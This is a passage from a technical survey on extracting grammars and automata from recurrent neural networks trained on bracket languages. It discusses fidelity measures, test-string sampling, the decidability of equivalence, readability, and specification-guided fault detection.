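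"Dyck-2 with a memory limit" is a good description of some networks but not others. A network that follows the Dyck-2 rule until it runs out of memory should make almost no mistakes up to some depth, even on combinations of brackets that never occurred in training. The LSTMs of Hewitt and colleagues behaved this way within their depth limits, but those of Sennhauser and Berwick made many more errors on distances missing from the training data, even when they had trained on longer ones. A shortage of memory can't explain that pattern, so the description is a poor one for those networks.

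A grammar that disagrees with the network at great depth can still serve as an explanation, but it needs a stated range, such as "up to depth 10". *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) builds the range into its method. It explains RNNs with formulas of linear temporal logic, a notation for properties of sequences, and the user chooses which region of strings to ask about. Suppose a network accepts all strings that consist only of a's or only of b's. For the region of strings that contain an a, the correct explanation is "every symbol is an a". The error of an explanation is the probability that a random string either satisfies the explanation or is an accepted string in the region, but not both. One could score a grammar the same way, by comparing it with the network only on strings that never have more than ten brackets open.

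### Three answers for every string

Each test string has three yes-or-no answers: one from the network, one from the grammar and one from the intended language. At least two of them must agree, which leaves four possibilities:

| Odd one out | Interpretation | Share of strings |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three agree | p₀ |
| Grammar | The extraction introduced an error | p_G |
| Network | The grammar leaves out a mistake of the network | p_N |
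| Intended language | The grammar reproduces a mistake of the network | p_I |

Fidelity, the agreement between grammar and network, is p₀ + p_I. The grammar's agreement with the intended language is p₀ + p_N, and the network's accuracy is p₀ + p_G.

If the extraction recovers the intended grammar exactly, p_G and p_I are both 0, so fidelity equals the network's accuracy. The grammar that generated the training data would therefore have 99.9% fidelity to a network with 99.9% accuracy, even if nobody had examined the network. On the training strings, the intended language would have had higher fidelity than the DFAs that Weiss and colleagues extracted from their two bracket networks, because the networks had classified all of those strings correctly.

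It is more informative to ask what share of the network's mistakes the grammar reproduces:

p_I / (p_I + p_N).

The intended grammar scores 0 on this measure, and a perfect description of a faulty network scores 1.

When the grammar and the network disagree on a string, it also matters which one accepts it. Slimi and colleagues define fidelity as the sum of |R(xᵢ) − A(xᵢ)| over the test inputs, where R is the network's output and A the automaton's. As written, this formula counts disagreements, so their reported scores of 100 are presumably percentages of agreement. They separately define "false alarms" as strings that the automaton accepts and the network rejects. If a network rejects deeply nested strings, a grammar with no depth limit produces only false alarms, whereas a missing production makes the grammar reject strings that the network accepts.

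### Choosing the test strings

Random strings can make a useless grammar look excellent. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 round brackets, and only 16,796 of them are balanced. A grammar that rejects everything therefore agrees with a perfect Dyck-1 network 98.4% of the time. Two other wrong grammars show how misleading the overall figure is:

| Grammar accepts | Agreement on all strings | On balanced strings | On unbalanced strings |
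|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Balanced strings up to depth 3 | 98.8% | 24.9% | 100% |
| Any string with ten of each bracket | 84.0% | 100% | 83.7% |

The grammar that accepts nothing has higher overall agreement than the one that at least requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The effect is stronger for Dyck-2, where fewer than two in 100,000 strings of this length are balanced.

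Sampling only balanced strings solves part of the problem, but most of these are shallow. Of the 16,796 balanced strings, only 151 reach depth 8 or more. A fair test therefore has to control depth and length directly:

1. **Fix the acceptance rule.** For a language model this includes the probability threshold.
2. **Draw balanced strings by depth and length.** Use equally many for each combination, including some beyond the training data.
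3. **Turn each one into near misses.** Add, delete or change one bracket, which a network that only counts can detect, and also swap neighbouring closing brackets of different kinds, which it can't.
4. **Add random strings.** They may expose mistakes that have nothing to do with nesting. Score them separately.
5. **Remove any string that the learner used during extraction.** The learner has already fitted the grammar to it.
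6. **Compare all three answers.** Report the four shares for each combination of depth and length, with balanced strings and near misses apart.

If 300 strings of one combination show no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement for that combination is below 1% with 95% confidence.

For the network that accepts Dyck-2 only up to depth 10, the ordinary Dyck-2 grammar would have 100% fidelity on balanced strings up to that depth and 0% on deeper ones. On near misses, it would have 100% fidelity at every depth. A single average would mostly reflect how many deep balanced strings the tester happened to include.

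### What an algorithm can prove

A proof that the grammar and the network agree on every string would be better than testing a sample, but such proofs are often impossible. Checking whether two DFAs accept the same strings takes polynomial time, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes. For nondeterministic automata, which can choose between several moves, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Among the classes compared earlier, equivalence is also decidable for visibly pushdown grammars with the same sorting of symbols. It is undecidable for context-free grammars in general, a result that Clark (2013), in *Learning Trees from Strings*, credits to Seymour Ginsburg.

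*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) considers RNN language models with unlimited precision and ReLU, a common activation function. It proves that no algorithm can always decide whether such a model gives every string the same probability as a given probabilistic automaton.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer for all programs. An RNN can simulate the program, one step per symbol, while reading a string of a's. While the program runs, the RNN gives aⁿ the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. If the program stops, the probabilities change. A one-state automaton gives aⁿ this same probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for every n, so the two are equivalent exactly when the program never stops. No algorithm can compute a distance between them either, since the distance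 would be zero only if they were equivalent. Limiting the comparison to strings up to a given length makes it decidable, but it can still take exponential time.

The halting argument does not apply to a real network because its precision is limited, but such a network still has far too many states to check. Marzouk and de la Higuera also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than a given amount on some string up to a given length. They argue that this result extends to LSTMs and to networks with limited precision. However, the network in that proof is trivial, since its output does not depend on which symbols it reads. The automaton encodes the hard logic problem, so the difficulty comes more from the automaton than from the network.

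Comparing the network with a context-free grammar (CFG) is harder than comparing it with the automaton. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary CFG generates every string over its alphabet. So even for a network that accepts every string, which is equivalent to a one-state DFA, no algorithm can check equivalence with every CFG. For a visibly pushdown grammar, the comparison is possible in principle, and the only obstacle is the size of the network.

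Checking all short strings is a practical substitute. There are about 22 million strings of up to 12 symbols over the Dyck-2 alphabet, 10,067 of them balanced, and a small network could classify them all.

### Same strings, different trees

Even a proof of equivalence would not show which structure a string has. Two grammars are weakly equivalent if they generate the same strings, and strongly equivalent if they also generate the same structures. Clark points out that every non-empty context-free language has infinitely many structurally different grammars. No set of labelled strings, however large, can single out one of them.

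Clark's example uses the learner that he and Eyraud designed. If it learns aⁿcbⁿ from acb and aacbb instead of c and acb, it returns a larger grammar, which allows all 14 ways of repeatedly splitting aacbb in two. The difference between the grammars comes entirely from the choice of examples, so it could not reveal anything about a network that had supplied them.

An algorithm can check whether two grammars are identical apart from the names of their nonterminals by trying every way of pairing the names. If the grammars from two extraction runs pass this check, they generate the same language, but grammars that fail it may still be equivalent. Regular languages don't have this problem because each has a unique smallest DFA. Clark defines a similar standard grammar for some substitutable languages, but Dyck-1 is not substitutable. Even if a standard grammar existed, it would depend only on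 the language, so it could not show which trees a network builds, or whether it builds any.

### How readable is the grammar?

For Dyck-2, the method of Yellin and Weiss gives a grammar with 10 nonterminals and 12 productions, although one nonterminal and four productions are enough. Some of the excess is easy to remove. In the version shown earlier, C can replace S, C1 and C2. This leaves

```
C → C C | P | Q
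P → ( C ) | ( )
Q → { C } | { }
```

Substituting the productions for P and Q then gives

```
C → C C | ( C ) | ( ) | { C } | { }
```

This grammar has five productions instead of four because it excludes the empty string. Each simplification step preserves the language, so no general equivalence test is needed. Deriving a few short strings by hand also helps, and would have exposed the productions missing from Yellin and Weiss's printed grammar.

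A shorter grammar is not always clearer. The shortest grammar for Dyck-1 in this field is B → a B b B | ε, but D → ε | ( D ) | D D arguably shows more plainly that one can put brackets around a balanced string or place two balanced strings side by side. Ghosh and Neider measure how easy a formula is to understand by its number of distinct subformulas, though they acknowledge that interpretability has no agreed definition. They object to DFAs not only because of their size but also because a DFA shows how to compute a language without showing what the language is. A production such as D → ( D ) comes closer to stating a fact about the language. Temporal logic can't do this for nested structure because it covers only some of the regular languages.

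Experiments with readers would be a better measure than size. One group could receive the grammar, another the DFA and a third a list of strings with the network's answers. All three would then predict its answers to new strings. Ordinary brackets would make a poor test because people already know the rule. An unfamiliar language, or a network with a known fault, would show whether the grammar itself helps. In *A research agenda for active automata learning*, Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues (2026) list what makes learned models useful as one of the field's four general challenges. They write that nobody has yet comprehensively studied which properties matter, such as a model's completeness, faithfulness or size.

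### What a grammar leaves out about the computation

A grammar inferred from a network's answers describes its behaviour, not its mechanism, so it can't distinguish the hand-built LSTM of Hewitt and colleagues from the state-space model of Sarrof and colleagues. After `({}`, the LSTM has erased the curly bracket from its second slot, while the state-space model still stores it as the latest bracket opened at depth 2. This difference never affects the answers, because the next bracket opened at that depth overwrites the old entry before the model would use it again.

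An automaton with one state for each hidden vector, as in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, preserves more detail about how the network organises its memory. Parity needs two states, one for even and one for odd, but a network may represent "even" by several vectors, and the automaton then has a state for each. L* would merge these states because every continuation gives the same output from each of them. Merging makes the automaton smaller but hides how the network represents "even".

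To test a claim about mechanism, researchers have to change a few units inside the network and leave the rest alone. For example, if one group of units stores the outermost bracket, changing the stored bracket from ( to { should change which bracket the network predicts at the very end, but not its predictions for the inner ones. Researchers can use the grammar to design such experiments, but they still have to find the units. Replacing the whole hidden state after one string with the state after another is not enough, because the network then behaves exactly as if it had processed the other string, which a membership query could have shown.

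### Checking a property and confirming it on the network

An incomplete description can still reveal faults if one checks each suspected fault on the network. In the specification-guided procedure of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, a forbidden string that the extracted DFA accepts counts as a fault only if the network accepts it too. Otherwise, L* uses the string to correct the DFA.

One fault was the string abcee. In the extracted DFA, the symbols abce formed a loop that returned to its starting state, which suggested that repeating them would produce more faults. The researchers ran the network on (abce)ⁿe for every n from 1 to 100, and it accepted all 100 strings, although the specification allowed none of them. For 81 of the 109 faults, an automated version of this search found a set of 100 strings, built by repeating a loop, that contained more than 20 faults.

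The same researchers trained seven networks to recognise chains of contact between people, as one might use to trace an infection. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data. The specification allowed only chains in which each person had met the next at some time, but the procedure found that every network accepted a chain of just two people who had never met. Random testing also found faults in all seven networks, but one of its chains had 71 people, which makes the error much harder to see. On the 138 specifications for artificial languages, random testing found more faults than the procedure did, 122 against 109, but its examples averaged 111 symbols, compared with 11 for the procedure.

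A context-free grammar can replace the extracted DFA when checking whether the network meets a requirement. A standard construction combines the grammar with a DFA for the forbidden strings, and an algorithm can then decide whether the grammar generates any of them. Suppose the network must never accept a string with more than three open brackets, and the extracted grammar is Dyck-1. The construction gives (((()))), and running the network on this string shows whether the network wrongly accepts it. The grammar's recursive productions take the place of the DFA's loops, so one can add brackets on both sides of the string to test how far the fault extends.

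A network may accept a forbidden string even if its extracted grammar generates none. For example, da Silva and Yovine tested a transformer that would fail a requirement to accept only balanced strings, although its extracted grammar meets that requirement. Because the network and grammar can differ, Khmelnitsky and colleagues also test the network on sampled strings before reporting that it meets a specification. Like the other sampling tests, this one provides little evidence about deeply nested strings if the sampler rarely draws them.
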